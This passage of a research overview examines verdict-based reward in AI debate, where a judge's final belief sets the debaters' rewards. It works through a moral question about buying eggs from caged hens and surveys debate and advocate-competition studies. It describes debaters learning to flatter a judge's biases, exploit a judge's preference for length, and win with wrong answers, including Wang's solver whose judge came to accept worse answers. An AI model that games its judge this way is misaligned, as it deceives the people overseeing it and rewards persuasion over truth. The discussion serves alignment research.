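# Rewarding AI debaters by the moral verdict the judge finally reaches

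## What is verdict-based reward in AI debate, and why was it proposed?

AI debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, reads the exchange and decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Researchers also use "debate" for a different technique, in which several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) distinguish the two in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. This section covers only debate with a judge.

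The judge's verdict is the answer the judge agrees with at the end of the debate, given as a choice or as a probability. Under verdict-based reward, a debater's reward depends only on whether, or how strongly, the verdict favors the answer it defended. The reward is a number that a training algorithm tries to increase, which makes whatever the debater did to get it more likely next time. A debater that is right but fails to convince the judge gets the losing debater's reward.

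Suppose a judge hears debates on two questions: whether it is wrong to buy eggs from caged hens, and whether cages shorten hens' lives. The first is a contested moral question, meaning that informed, careful people still disagree about it. The judge starts out 80% confident that buying the eggs is not wrong, and this starting belief is the judge's prior. The second question is factual and has, at least in principle, an answer key, because someone could compare death rates in flocks with and without cages. With an answer key, researchers can compute accuracy, the share of verdicts that match it. Without one, they can still compute a debater's win rate, the share of debates in which the judge takes its side.

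### The game

Irving and his co-authors set out the simplest version in five steps.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater maximizes its probability of winning.

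The system trains by debating itself. This method, called self-play, also produced the strongest Go programs. Irving and colleagues liked it because it keeps the two sides evenly matched and gives a debater a better opponent as it improves. They expected a model that predicts human verdicts to judge most of the training debates, because people are slow and expensive. After training, the user can skip the debate by stopping at step 2 and taking the system's first answer, so what it learned from the verdicts directly affects the answers it gives.

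Researchers still use this design, with some changes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to play both a solver, which answers a mathematics question, and a critic, which argues that the answer is wrong. A weaker model judges each exchange eight times. The solver's reward is the share of the eight votes it wins, and the critic's reward is the remaining share.

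Other studies turn the verdict into a number differently. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, rewarded each speech with the confidence they expected the judge to have in that side at the end of the debate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, worked mostly with human debaters and scored each one by the logarithm of the judge's final probability for its answer. Suppose the hen debate moves the judge from 80% to 60% confident that buying the eggs is not wrong. The debaters then earn:

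| Form of the reward | Debater for "not wrong" | Debater for "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1 | 0 |
| Judge's final confidence (Arnesen and colleagues) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Base-2 logarithm of final probability (Michael and colleagues) | −0.74 | −1.32 |
| Share of eight votes, if they split five to three (Kenton and colleagues) | 0.625 | 0.375 |

The debaters' logarithmic scores don't add up to a constant, so that version isn't strictly zero-sum, but each debater still scores higher whenever the judge moves toward its side.

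Experiments also differ in who picks the sides. In the original proposal, each debater chooses which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues considered this a safety feature because no debater is rewarded specifically for fooling the judge. Many experiments instead assign the sides, telling one debater to defend an answer the experimenters know to be false. This gives a clear test of whether the debater with the true answer wins, but it requires asking a system to mislead.

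### Saying something true and useful, or winning agreement

The proposal suggested telling the judge that the winner is the debater "who said the most useful true thing." This is a different standard from agreement, and in the hen debate the two could pick different winners. The debater arguing "wrong" moved the judge by twenty points. Perhaps it told the judge several true things about cages that the judge had never heard, while its opponent repeated what the judge already thought. It would then have a good claim to win under the original instruction, but it loses in every row of the table because the judge still leans towards "not wrong".

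The original instructions also differed in other ways from simply rewarding agreement with the judge's verdict. Irving and colleagues suggested telling judges to punish a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it, even if the debate then leaves the question unanswered. They also wanted a debater to be able to win by admitting ignorance and showing that it is justified. When both debaters defend the same answer, agreement with the verdict can't separate them, so the judge has to look at what they said.

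In practice, researchers usually use agreement in place of the fuller standard. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They told their AI judge to determine who made "the more convincing case" and which stance was right, and the judge's final output was a stance. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges picked the statement they believed correct. AI judges given a starting belief were also told to take it into account, so their verdicts were designed to reflect that belief.

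The substitution is understandable because a judge can report a belief in one word or number, while rating the truth and usefulness of every statement takes much longer and requires knowledge the judge may not have. Even Irving used both criteria in an interview, Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He described the judge as picking whoever told the most useful true thing, and later said that a user who judges personally ends up with "who you believe is the right answer." His interviewer pointed out that the word "useful" implicitly brings in ethics. Irving agreed, and said that a debate about what someone should do would have to cover ethics and metaethics as well as strategy.

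### Why pay for a verdict at all

Some tasks are hard to do but easy to check. In the interview, Irving gave the example of gymnastics, where he can't do a flip but can recognize a graceful one. For such tasks, a person can rate what the AI does. This doesn't work well when an answer looks good but has a flaw the person would never spot. A second AI system can then point out the flaw. Its criticism may also be faulty, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the two continue until the dispute reaches something the person can settle. OpenAI's 2018 announcement *AI safety via debate*, which has the same title as the paper, compares this to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

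Kenton and colleagues point out that if reliable labels existed, one would train on them instead of using debate. They list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that lack such labels, along with open-ended research and summarizing very long documents, so moral questions are part of the case for debate. Their own experiments, however, used mathematics problems, because they needed an answer key to tell whether the judge was wrong.

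The obvious alternative to debate is consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer to a judge and has no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a comparison condition and made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, that method teaches a model to sound truthful. Arnesen and colleagues found that their AI judge, before they retrained it, agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. In a variant called open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues prefer this variant as a baseline because forcing a consultant to argue for something false can make debate look better than it is.

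In the consultancy study, Michael and colleagues scored the judges as well as the debaters. A judge's score was the logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. This gave judges a reason to think hard and report what they believed. But this scoring requires a known correct answer, so it can't be used when the question is whether buying the hens' eggs is wrong.

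### Lying and refuting

The scheme depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater who lies against an able opponent will usually lose, and a debater rewarded only for winning will learn to tell the truth. They hope that honesty is the strategy at every Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

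Under this rule, a debater learns to persuade a given judge, whether or not the conclusion is true. The hope is that when the opponent is strong, the true conclusion will also be the most persuasive. Its proposers admitted that training an AI to be as convincing as possible "sounds similar to training for deception." They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but nobody had a definition of honesty to base the reward on, and two debaters with a shared reward could agree on a consistent lie. They therefore kept the debaters in competition.

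"AI Safety via Debate" tested the claim in a small experiment. The judge was an image classifier that identified handwritten digits from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had named in advance. The true digit won 88.9% of the time. The liar's wins were concentrated on particular digits, since a 5 was easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Winning through the judge's regular mistakes in this way is a small example of judge hacking.

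The debaters in that game could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them, and Irving and colleagues say debate needs evidence of this kind. Two people can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody shows the coin. Flock records can serve as that evidence for the factual hen question. On the moral question, a debater can show the judge records or photographs of a cage, but no one can reveal the step from there to "wrong" the way a debater reveals a pixel.

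The meaning of "lie" is also unclear here. Carro and colleagues object that earlier experiments treated lying as defending the answer marked false, when lying also requires believing that what one says is false. A debater that defends "not wrong" may be sincere, so the central claim needs a different reading on a contested moral question, perhaps that a bad moral argument is harder to sustain than to expose. That may be true, but it is a further claim, and an experiment with six pixels of a handwritten digit provides very little evidence for it.

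### One line of argument for a whole tree

A full treatment of almost any question forms a tree of arguments, since every point invites several replies and each reply invites several more. The judge in a debate hears only one path through this tree. Irving and colleagues use a question about where to go on vacation to explain why one path might be enough. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no better objection, Bali wins. The judge doesn't need to hear about beaches or flight times, because Alice would have used a stronger objection to Bali if there were one. Her failure to find one is good evidence about the branches the judge never saw, but only if she is good at debating.

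The factual debate about hens could run the same way. One debater cites higher death rates in caged flocks, the other replies that those flocks were older, and the first produces a comparison of flocks of equal age, which the judge can look up. The moral debate might start with the hens' suffering and move to whether one shopper's purchase makes any difference. It could easily end on a premise such as "it is wrong to support cruelty even when one's own share changes nothing," which the judge has to accept or reject without any data that could settle it.

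The proposal backs the tree picture with a comparison from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. The comparison replaces the human judge with a simple, fast procedure that, working alone, can solve only the easy problems known as P. If one all-powerful adviser gives it solutions to check, it reaches the larger class NP. With two all-powerful debaters it reaches PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and which computer scientists believe to be far larger than NP. For example, to count the primes below an enormous number, Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range, Bob names the half where she is lying, and they keep halving until one number is left, which the judge tests. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *Debate is efficient with your time*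 that the judge needs to look at only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. But real debaters have limited computing power, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) recounts how Barnes showed in 2020 that the existing protocols can then fail, because an argument may contain an error that neither side can find. The 2018 theorem also assumes a judge that never makes a mistake and is chosen to suit the problem. Nobody can choose a judge for the hen question that way without first knowing what a correct moral verdict is. Irving and colleagues themselves call these arguments "analogies only."

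### The authors' doubts about moral questions

Irving and colleagues recognized from the beginning that debate might fail on moral questions. After describing an informal game in which people debate whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, they noted that someone could trust debate for cats and dogs but still doubt it for "complex moral questions." They asked, "will humans be convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments?" They had no answer, and listed experiments on moral questions with biased judges as future work. OpenAI was blunter in its announcement, conceding that human judges might "believe whatever they want to believe."

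The concern was belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether one already likes its conclusion. A short debate makes this worse. The debater for "wrong" may rely on a premise that both debaters grant but the judge rejects, such as that a hen's suffering matters morally at all. With room for only one line of argument, the debater may never persuade the judge to accept that premise. Suggested remedies included majority votes of several judges, training for judges, and working out which questions people can't judge reliably.

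A year later, Irving and Amanda Askell described debate as an amplifier in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Debaters will point out a judge's biases if the judge will then drop them, which leads to a better verdict than the judge could have reached alone, but they will flatter the biases of a judge who welcomes it. Irving and Askell conclude that debate might work above some threshold of judging ability and fail below it. They call the threshold "only intuition" and add that it could differ widely from question to question.

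Both explanations could apply to the hen judge. The judge may be 80% confident in "not wrong" because they have never thought about what life in a cage is like, in which case the debater for "wrong" can raise much that they haven't considered. Or the judge may like cheap eggs, and the debater for "not wrong" can keep offering comfortable reasons until the judge reaches 95%. The judge may also have thought about hens for years and be right. The verdict is the same whether flattery or good argument brought the judge to 95%.

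Irving told the Future of Life Institute that if people disagree too much about a question, or judge it too unreliably, a debater should, as a fallback, be able to win by saying that nobody knows the answer yet. A reward given only for a verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong" can't reward that answer.

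## What does the rule give debaters reason to do?

Under a verdict-based rule, a debater's reward depends on the judge's initial view as well as on how well the debater argues. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how the two combine, though no real judge adds up arguments this neatly.

The model works in log-odds, a scale for probabilities on which separate pieces of evidence simply add. To find the log-odds of an answer, divide the probability that it is right by the probability that it isn't, and take the natural logarithm. An even chance comes out at 0, 80% at 1.39, 95% at 2.94 and 20% at −1.39. The judge's verdict is then a sum:

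*final log-odds for a side = the judge's prior log-odds for that side + its persuasive strength − the opponent's persuasive strength*

Persuasive strength is how far a debater's speeches move this particular judge, for good reasons or bad. The judge in the hen debate begins 80% confident that buying eggs from caged hens is not wrong. Suppose the debater for "wrong" argues better and has a net advantage of 1.0 in log-odds. An undecided judge would finish 73% confident in "wrong". This judge's log-odds for "not wrong" fall from 1.39 to 0.39, which is about 60% confidence, so the better-argued side loses.

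The judge may not have made a mistake, since someone with good grounds for being 80% confident shouldn't discard them after one debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* takes the same approach in its instructions to AI judges, which allow a judge to revise its stated belief if the debate provides "sufficiently strong reasons". But the debaters' reward depends on both what they contributed and what the judge already thought.

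### Taking the popular side

With this judge, "wrong" wins only if its advantage is larger than 1.39, enough to move an undecided judge past 80%. With a judge who starts out 95% confident in "not wrong", the advantage has to exceed 2.94. Below these thresholds, a debater that can choose its side earns more by defending "not wrong", even if the case for "wrong" is stronger.

If both debaters follow that incentive, both defend "not wrong" and the judge never hears the case for "wrong". Irving and colleagues considered the free choice of answers a safety feature, but it also rewards a debater for dropping an unpopular answer that it could have defended well. Carro and colleagues have tested whether language models choose sides this way.

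Assigning sides at random is fair to the debaters over many debates, because each gets the popular side half the time. It also means somebody always argues for "wrong". But the hen debate still ends at 60% for "not wrong", because the judge's prior affects the verdict whichever debater takes which side. Removing the prior's effect would require a different reward, such as one based on how far the judge's view moves, which has its own difficulties.

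### Good reasons and everything else

Persuasive strength lumps together things that a designer would want to reward and things that a designer wouldn't. Part of it is the force of the reasons, meaning how far a speech would move a judge who weighed it correctly. The rest is whatever makes the actual judge move further than that, or less far: length, a confident tone, the order of the points, how pleasant the conclusion is to believe. With that split, the true answer wins when

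*the judge's prior log-odds for it + its lead in reasons + its lead in everything else > 0*

Irving and colleagues' central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, is in effect a bet that the debater arguing for the truth usually has a large lead in reasons. Self-play is supposed to keep the lead in everything else close to zero, because the same model argues both sides with the same tricks. This works only if the tricks help both sides equally, and they may not. For example, most judges of the hen debate buy eggs, so if two debaters are equally good at flattery, the one telling judges they have done nothing wrong will gain more from it.

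*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that restyling one side's speeches, with the same underlying evidence, moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side whether or not it was right. From an even split, that is a shift of about 0.35 in log-odds. If "wrong" were the true answer and led by 1.6 in reasons, it would narrowly beat the hen judge's prior of 1.39, but a stylistic edge of 0.35 for the other side would reverse the result.

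Under the formula, a debater on the correct side can also argue badly and still earn the reward when the judge's prior happens to be right, so its wins do little to teach it good arguments. Experimenters can observe only the total persuasive strength, not its two parts separately. On factual questions, they can at least use an answer key to check whether the total tends to favor the truth, but the hen question has no answer key, and people who disagree about the answer will often disagree about which reasons ought to have moved the judge.

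### Fitting the argument to the judge

A debater can fit its case to a judge by choosing the side the judge favors, premises the judge already accepts, or a style the judge likes. All three raise the chance of winning, but they don't all do the same damage.

A debater's choice of side changes the answer the system gives. Someone who asks whether buying the eggs is wrong gets a forecast of what a judge would say. The forecast is useful if the judge's opinion is good evidence about the question, but then the debate adds little.

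A change of style doesn't change the answer or the reasons, and it is often harmless. Explaining flock mortality in plain words helps someone who has never seen a farm. Style becomes a problem when it sways the judge without helping them understand anything. Kenton and colleagues saw this in preliminary experiments that didn't limit the length of the critic's speeches. The AI judge favored long answers, so the critic soon dominated the game by writing at great length, and the researchers had to restrict its turn to keep the game balanced.

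Premises are the hard case, because every argument needs premises that its hearer accepts. A debater who opens with "hens have rights" won't persuade a judge who thinks they don't, however valid the rest of the argument is. Suppose the same judge thinks it would be wrong to keep a dog in a crate too small to turn around in, just to save a few dollars a month. The debater can start from that belief and ask which difference between dogs and hens is supposed to matter. This tailors the argument to the judge, but it is also ordinary moral reasoning. It's hard to see how else anyone could change this judge's mind for a good reason.

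Now suppose the judge also tends to think that whatever is legal is acceptable. The debater for "not wrong" can point out that the cages are legal where the judge lives, and stop there. This argument starts from the judge's own premises too, but it seems much worse. The difference can't just be whether the debater believes the premise. It is hard to establish what an AI system believes, and an argument from a premise the speaker rejects can still teach hearers something about their own views.

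A more promising test is whether the argument still persuades the judge after the judge has heard the best objection to its premise. If the opponent lists a few cruel things that used to be legal, the judge will probably stop believing that legality settles the matter, and the argument based on it will fail. The argument from the dog may still persuade the judge after a similar challenge. On this view, arguing from the judge's premises is legitimate as long as somebody is free to challenge them and has a reason to. Competition often provides that reason, but not when both debaters rely on the same doubtful premise, or when the judge marks down anyone who questions one of the judge's favorite beliefs.

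An argument from the judge's own premises may not settle which belief the judge should give up, even if the conclusion follows from them. Suppose the judge is 90% sure of each of two premises that together imply that buying the eggs is wrong. The rules of probability then require at least 80% confidence in "wrong", since the chance that at least one premise is false is at most 20%. The judge's actual confidence in "wrong" is 20%, so at least one of these beliefs has to change. One debater will tell the judge to accept the conclusion, and the other will say that the conclusion is so implausible that one of the premises must be false. Both responses are reasonable, but the reward goes to whichever debater finds the belief that the judge is most willing to give up, which may not be the false one.

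### A vote or a probability

How much a debater gains by arguing better depends on the form of the reward. The table shows what the debater for "wrong" earns before the hen judge, first if the judge votes for the likelier answer and then if the reward is the judge's final probability.

| Net advantage for "wrong" | Judge's final belief in "wrong" | Reward from a vote | Reward from the probability |
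|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 0 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 40% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 53% | 1 | 0.53 |
| 2.0 | 65% | 1 | 0.65 |

With a single vote, a debater that improves from no advantage to an advantage of 1.0 doubles the judge's confidence in its answer but still receives no reward. When every reward is zero, the training algorithm can't distinguish the speeches that came closer to winning. Basing the reward on the judge's probability instead gives the debater credit for each improvement. The difference is smaller in practice, because judges' votes are noisy and designers can collect several of them. With eight votes per exchange, as in Kenton and colleagues' work, the reward rises more gradually.

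Neither form changes which side is popular. "Not wrong" earns a higher reward under both until the advantage for "wrong" passes 1.39, because the judge's probability for "wrong" is below one half until then.

One weakness of the probability reward is that it gives a debater less for shifting a judge who is confident in the opposite verdict. An advantage of 1.0 gains the debater for "wrong" twenty percentage points when the judge starts at 80%, but only about seven and a half when the judge starts at 95%. The logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used gives more for shifting the more confident judge. In base 2, the same advantage gains the debater 1.02 points with the 80% judge and 1.32 with the 95% judge.

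Rewarding debaters by the judge's probability also gives the leading debater a reason to keep raising the judge's confidence. If the arguments support 60% confidence in its side, a debater rewarded by the vote has already won and gains nothing by exaggerating. A debater rewarded by the probability gets a higher reward at 95% than at 60%, and only its opponent's replies limit how far it exaggerates. This matters for contested moral questions, where the arguments often justify moderate confidence at most.

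### Does an honest vote teach debaters to argue well?

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has objected that a judge who simply votes their honest opinion trains debaters badly. The judge's instructions need to make honesty the winning strategy for fully trained debaters, give useful feedback while both debaters are still poor, and be something a person would really carry out. Demski argues that honest voting fails during training and may also fail at the end of it.

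Demski's example is a long list of numbers that the judge can't add up alone. The debaters are supposed to learn to split the problem. One states the total and the sums of the two halves, the other says which of those two sums is false, and they continue until they reach a sum that the judge can check. Early in training, neither debater is reliable, so the judge learns almost nothing from a claim about half the list, and a debater gains nothing by making one. A debater also gains little by catching the opponent in a false sum, because that doesn't show that its own total is right. Late in training, the judge may have learned that whoever answers first is usually truthful. The judge then believes the first debater and ignores the second, so the first has no reason to support its answer.

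The same thing could happen with the hens. The debater for "not wrong" invents a statistic, its opponent exposes the invention, and the judge is less impressed but still 60% confident that buying the eggs isn't wrong. If the judge votes honestly, the debater that invented the statistic wins.

Some obvious fixes to the rule would create new problems. One is to treat an unanswered point as established, as high-school debate judges often do, but Demski thinks this would reward whoever speaks last. Another is to make a debater lose as soon as the judge catches it in a falsehood. This rewards saying as little as possible, because each supporting claim is another statement the judge could find false.

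Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original proposal, replied that the judge's trust should depend on how much debate is left. When no time remains, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said. When time remains and nobody has challenged a statement, the judge assumes that its speaker could have defended it in a debate of the remaining length. Under the rules OpenAI was using at the end of 2019, challenging a statement starts a shorter debate about that statement alone, and the winner of that debate wins the whole debate. Under these norms, a debater that justifies its answer beats one that doesn't. A dishonest justification may succeed at first, but the opponent will eventually learn to challenge it.

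Christiano granted that the judge's assumption is false early in training, when debaters can't yet defend much. He also called it an open research question how much a judge may infer from an unchallenged statement, but doubted that this was what was holding the experiments back.

The reply works well for sums. It asks the judge to follow a procedure instead of just reporting an opinion, so it concedes part of the objection. It also depends on the judge's prior beliefs, because the chain of challenges ends at a small claim that the judge must decide with no time left. For the list of numbers, that claim is about something like 17 + 25, and the judge's prior belief about it is very reliable. A chain of challenges about hens may end at a moral premise that the judge can't check. In that case, the judge's prior belief about the premise decides the whole debate.

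Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, defended the honest vote and suggested training debaters on records of human debates first, so that they don't have to learn everything from wins and losses. Kosoy also had in mind yes-or-no questions with assigned sides, where the judge can't tell in advance which debater is more likely to be right. Demski agreed that this greatly reduces the problem. But a judge who is 80% confident about the hens believes that they *can* tell in advance, so this only partly solves the problem for that question.

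The worry about feedback has some experimental support even where answers are easy to check. Kenton and colleagues trained a debater to convince the judge of the truth on mathematics problems and found that its reward rose only slowly.

### Committing to a rule in advance

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) considers a judge who announces beforehand which side will win for each pair of arguments, instead of voting for the side they find more convincing. In its example, a politician wants to know whether raising the minimum wage has usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Two economists, one on each side, may each submit four historical cases, and the politician can check that each case is genuine. One economist has 32 supporting cases and the other has only 8. Both can easily produce four, so a politician who reads the submissions and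 then votes for the more convincing side learns nothing from them.

The politician can learn a lot by making an arbitrary demand. Under one rule that Heckett and Conitzer study, the politician ranks all possible submissions at random, announces the ranking, and gives the win to the higher-ranked submission. The economist with 32 cases can assemble 35,960 sets of four, while the one with 8 can assemble 70, so the better-supported side holds the top-ranked set about 99.8% of the time. If the economists know each other's evidence, the politician can use a more elaborate rule to pick the right one at least 99.99% of the time.

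This is an elegant way of keeping the judge's prior out of the result, and it shows that the honest vote isn't the only option. It requires arguments the judge can verify, and a question on which the right side has more of them. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that checking whether a given debate has any perfect rule is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for large cases. The hen question has a more basic problem. An ingenious debater can produce any number of examples in which buying something from a cruel industry seems fine, or seems terrible, so their number is poor evidence about which view is correct.

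### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, define feature debate, a version of debate simple enough to prove things about. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for a number that depends on some of them. Both debaters see the entire list. Each states an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time, for *N* turns each. The judge starts with correct probabilities for every way the world might be, updates them on the revealed features, and forms a best estimate of the answer. A debater's reward is the distance between its opponent's answer and that estimate, minus the distance between its own answer and the estimate. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about the features because an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it.

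In this game, a debater's best opening answer is a forecast of the judge's final belief. Kovařík and Carey prove this most clearly for a version in which each feature is an independent piece of evidence. There, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to state exactly the belief the judge will end with. In log-odds, that belief is the judge's prior, plus the *N* strongest pieces of evidence on one side, minus the *N* strongest on the other, the same sum as in the illustration above. Before the hen judge, both debaters would open by saying there is a 60% chance that buying the eggs is not wrong. Neither would be trying to mislead anyone, but their answer would be only as good as the judge's final belief.

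The accuracy of that belief depends on how many features determine the answer. If there are at most *N*, telling the truth wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. Even one more feature removes this guarantee. For some questions the worst-case error is then as large as possible, and for others it averages one half on a scale from 0 to 1.

Kovařík and Carey build these bad questions in several ways, each with a counterpart in ordinary argument. Some questions are unfair to one side. For example, buying the eggs might be wrong only if four separate conditions all hold. If all four do hold but the judge gives each an even chance, a debater with time to establish two of them leaves the judge only 25% convinced, while its opponent only has to fill its turns with irrelevant truths. Other questions are unstable because each new fact reverses the answer. A judge who never expects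 another surprise will swing from near-certainty on one side to near-certainty on the other, and the last speaker wins. A debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem with an equally unlikely solution, which its opponent has to use a turn to explain.

These failures suggest a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If reversing the order of the speeches changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Passing the check is much weaker evidence that the debate does track the truth. If the judge simply adds up the evidence, order makes no difference, but the judge's prior can still make the wrong side win.

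The positive results depend on an unusually good judge, whose prior probabilities match the true distribution of the world. Kovařík and Carey leave judges with biased priors to future work, but the effect is easy to calculate in the additive version. If the correct prior is 50% and the judge's is 80%, the verdict will be off by 1.39 in log-odds however long the debate lasts. A longer debate helps only if it brings out enough evidence on one side to outweigh the error.

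The judge in feature debate also knows how the features combine into an answer, and lacks only their values. Someone who wonders whether cages shorten hens' lives is in roughly that position. On a moral question, the uncertainty is often about how the features combine. Two people can agree on every fact about the cages, the hens and the price of eggs, and still disagree about whether those facts add up to "wrong" or "not wrong". Revealing more features won't settle that disagreement, because it is about the function that combines them.

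### What economists know about rival advocates

Economists studied competing advocates decades before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, in a setting where the information is verifiable. They found that the effect of competition depends on the decision maker. A strategically sophisticated decision maker who knows a lot about the subject and the parties' motives may not need competition, because they can treat whatever a party leaves out as bad news for that party. Competition isn't generally enough for a naive or poorly informed decision maker, but if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove the need for knowledge and sophistication.

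That last result is the encouraging one for debate, which is meant to help judges who know less than the debaters. The reason, as Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarize it in *Competition in Persuasion*, is that the whole truth comes out if, whatever it is, some party wants it known. Debaters on opposite assigned sides meet this condition for the factual hen question, because one of them gains from revealing the death rates, whichever side the rates support. Debaters who choose their own sides may not meet it, because if both have settled on "not wrong", neither gains by producing evidence for "wrong".

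Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competition can reduce what people learn. In their example, two drug companies can each publish trials only of their own drug. Each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing, although the two would have published everything if they had colluded. If each company could also publish trials of its rival's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. The difference is whether each party can reveal alone as much as all of them could together. A debater can attack its opponent's case as well as promote its own, so in this respect debate is well designed. But Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the audience processes everything without effort and cannot be distracted by useless messages, and a debater that stalls exploits a judge who doesn't meet those assumptions.

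*Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari 2021) drops the assumption that claims are verifiable. It studies two well-informed advocates with opposed interests, who can misreport the facts but lose more the bigger the lie. Misreporting happens in every equilibrium. In some equilibria the decision maker still learns everything, but Vaccari shows that these rest on implausible beliefs. In the more plausible ones, the decision maker learns the truth only some of the time, and most reliably when one option is much better than the other, so rival advocates help least when the options are close. Under these conditions, an inquisitorial procedure, in which the court investigates for itself, can do better than an adversarial one.

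Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, ask when adding a second, oppositely biased source helps the receiver. It helps if the new source loses enough by lying, because it then limits the first source's distortions without adding many of its own. But a sufficiently skeptical receiver can learn almost everything from a single source and may be better off without the second. AI debate's advantage over consultancy therefore depends partly on how gullible the judge is.

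*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) has the closest match to the probability reward. Its advocates earn a reward that rises linearly with the decision maker's belief, and they can hide evidence but can't falsify it. If disclosure is free, an advocate discloses exactly what it would have disclosed without a rival, though the decision maker still gains from hearing the rival's evidence. If disclosure is costly, an advocate holds back more when it has a rival, because it expects the rival's evidence to pull the decision maker toward the truth anyway. The decision maker can then end up worse off than with one advocate, even when the two want opposite verdicts. A tight word limit may work somewhat like such a cost, since including one piece of evidence means leaving out another.

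The effect reverses when advocates lose something by hiding evidence. Each advocate's disclosures then encourage the other to disclose more, and the decision maker always benefits from a second advocate. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges punish misleading statements, which would move debate in that direction. A reward based only on the verdict would not, because a lie or an omission then lowers a debater's reward only to the extent that it changes the judge's mind.

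## When answers can be checked, does training for the verdict reward truth?

With an answer key, researchers can test whether debaters that learn to win also learn to be right. They train or select the debaters using only the judge's verdicts, then use the key to measure accuracy. Some experiments measure how often the judge is right. Others let a debater produce its own answer and measure how often that answer is right.

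### Why a rising win rate proves little

Suppose a solver proposes answers to math problems and wins whenever the judge accepts an answer. Its win rate depends on how many of its answers are right and how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Solver's answers that are right | Judge accepts a right answer | Judge accepts a wrong answer | Solver's win rate |
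|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 90% | 30% | 66% |
| Solver learns mathematics | 75% | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Solver learns to fool the judge | 60% | 90% | 52.5% | 75% |
| Solver gets worse but more convincing | 50% | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Solver learns mathematics, critic learns to bluff | 75% | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Three very different training outcomes produce the same 75% win rate. In the last row, the solver's win rate falls even though its answers have improved. A critic's win rate is just as ambiguous, since it is 100% minus the solver's.

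This happens with real models too. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on school-level word problems, with an AI judge's approval as the reward and no opponent. In one run, the judge went from accepting 69% of answers to new problems to accepting 90%, while the share of right answers went from 61% to 59%. With a different judge of about the same size, acceptance rose from 65% to 93% and the share of right answers fell to 44%. When Wang used the answer key as the reward, the model's accuracy rose by about five points, so it could have learned more mathematics from the same problems. A larger judge accepted one wrong answer in which every step was right until the end, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

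Wang also found that judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less in the end. But even the best judge came to accept about half of the wrong answers.

### Stories the judge couldn't read

The first encouraging results for debate came from reading comprehension tasks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. Two AI debaters read the story and defended assigned answers, one right and one wrong, before a judge who hadn't read it. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine.

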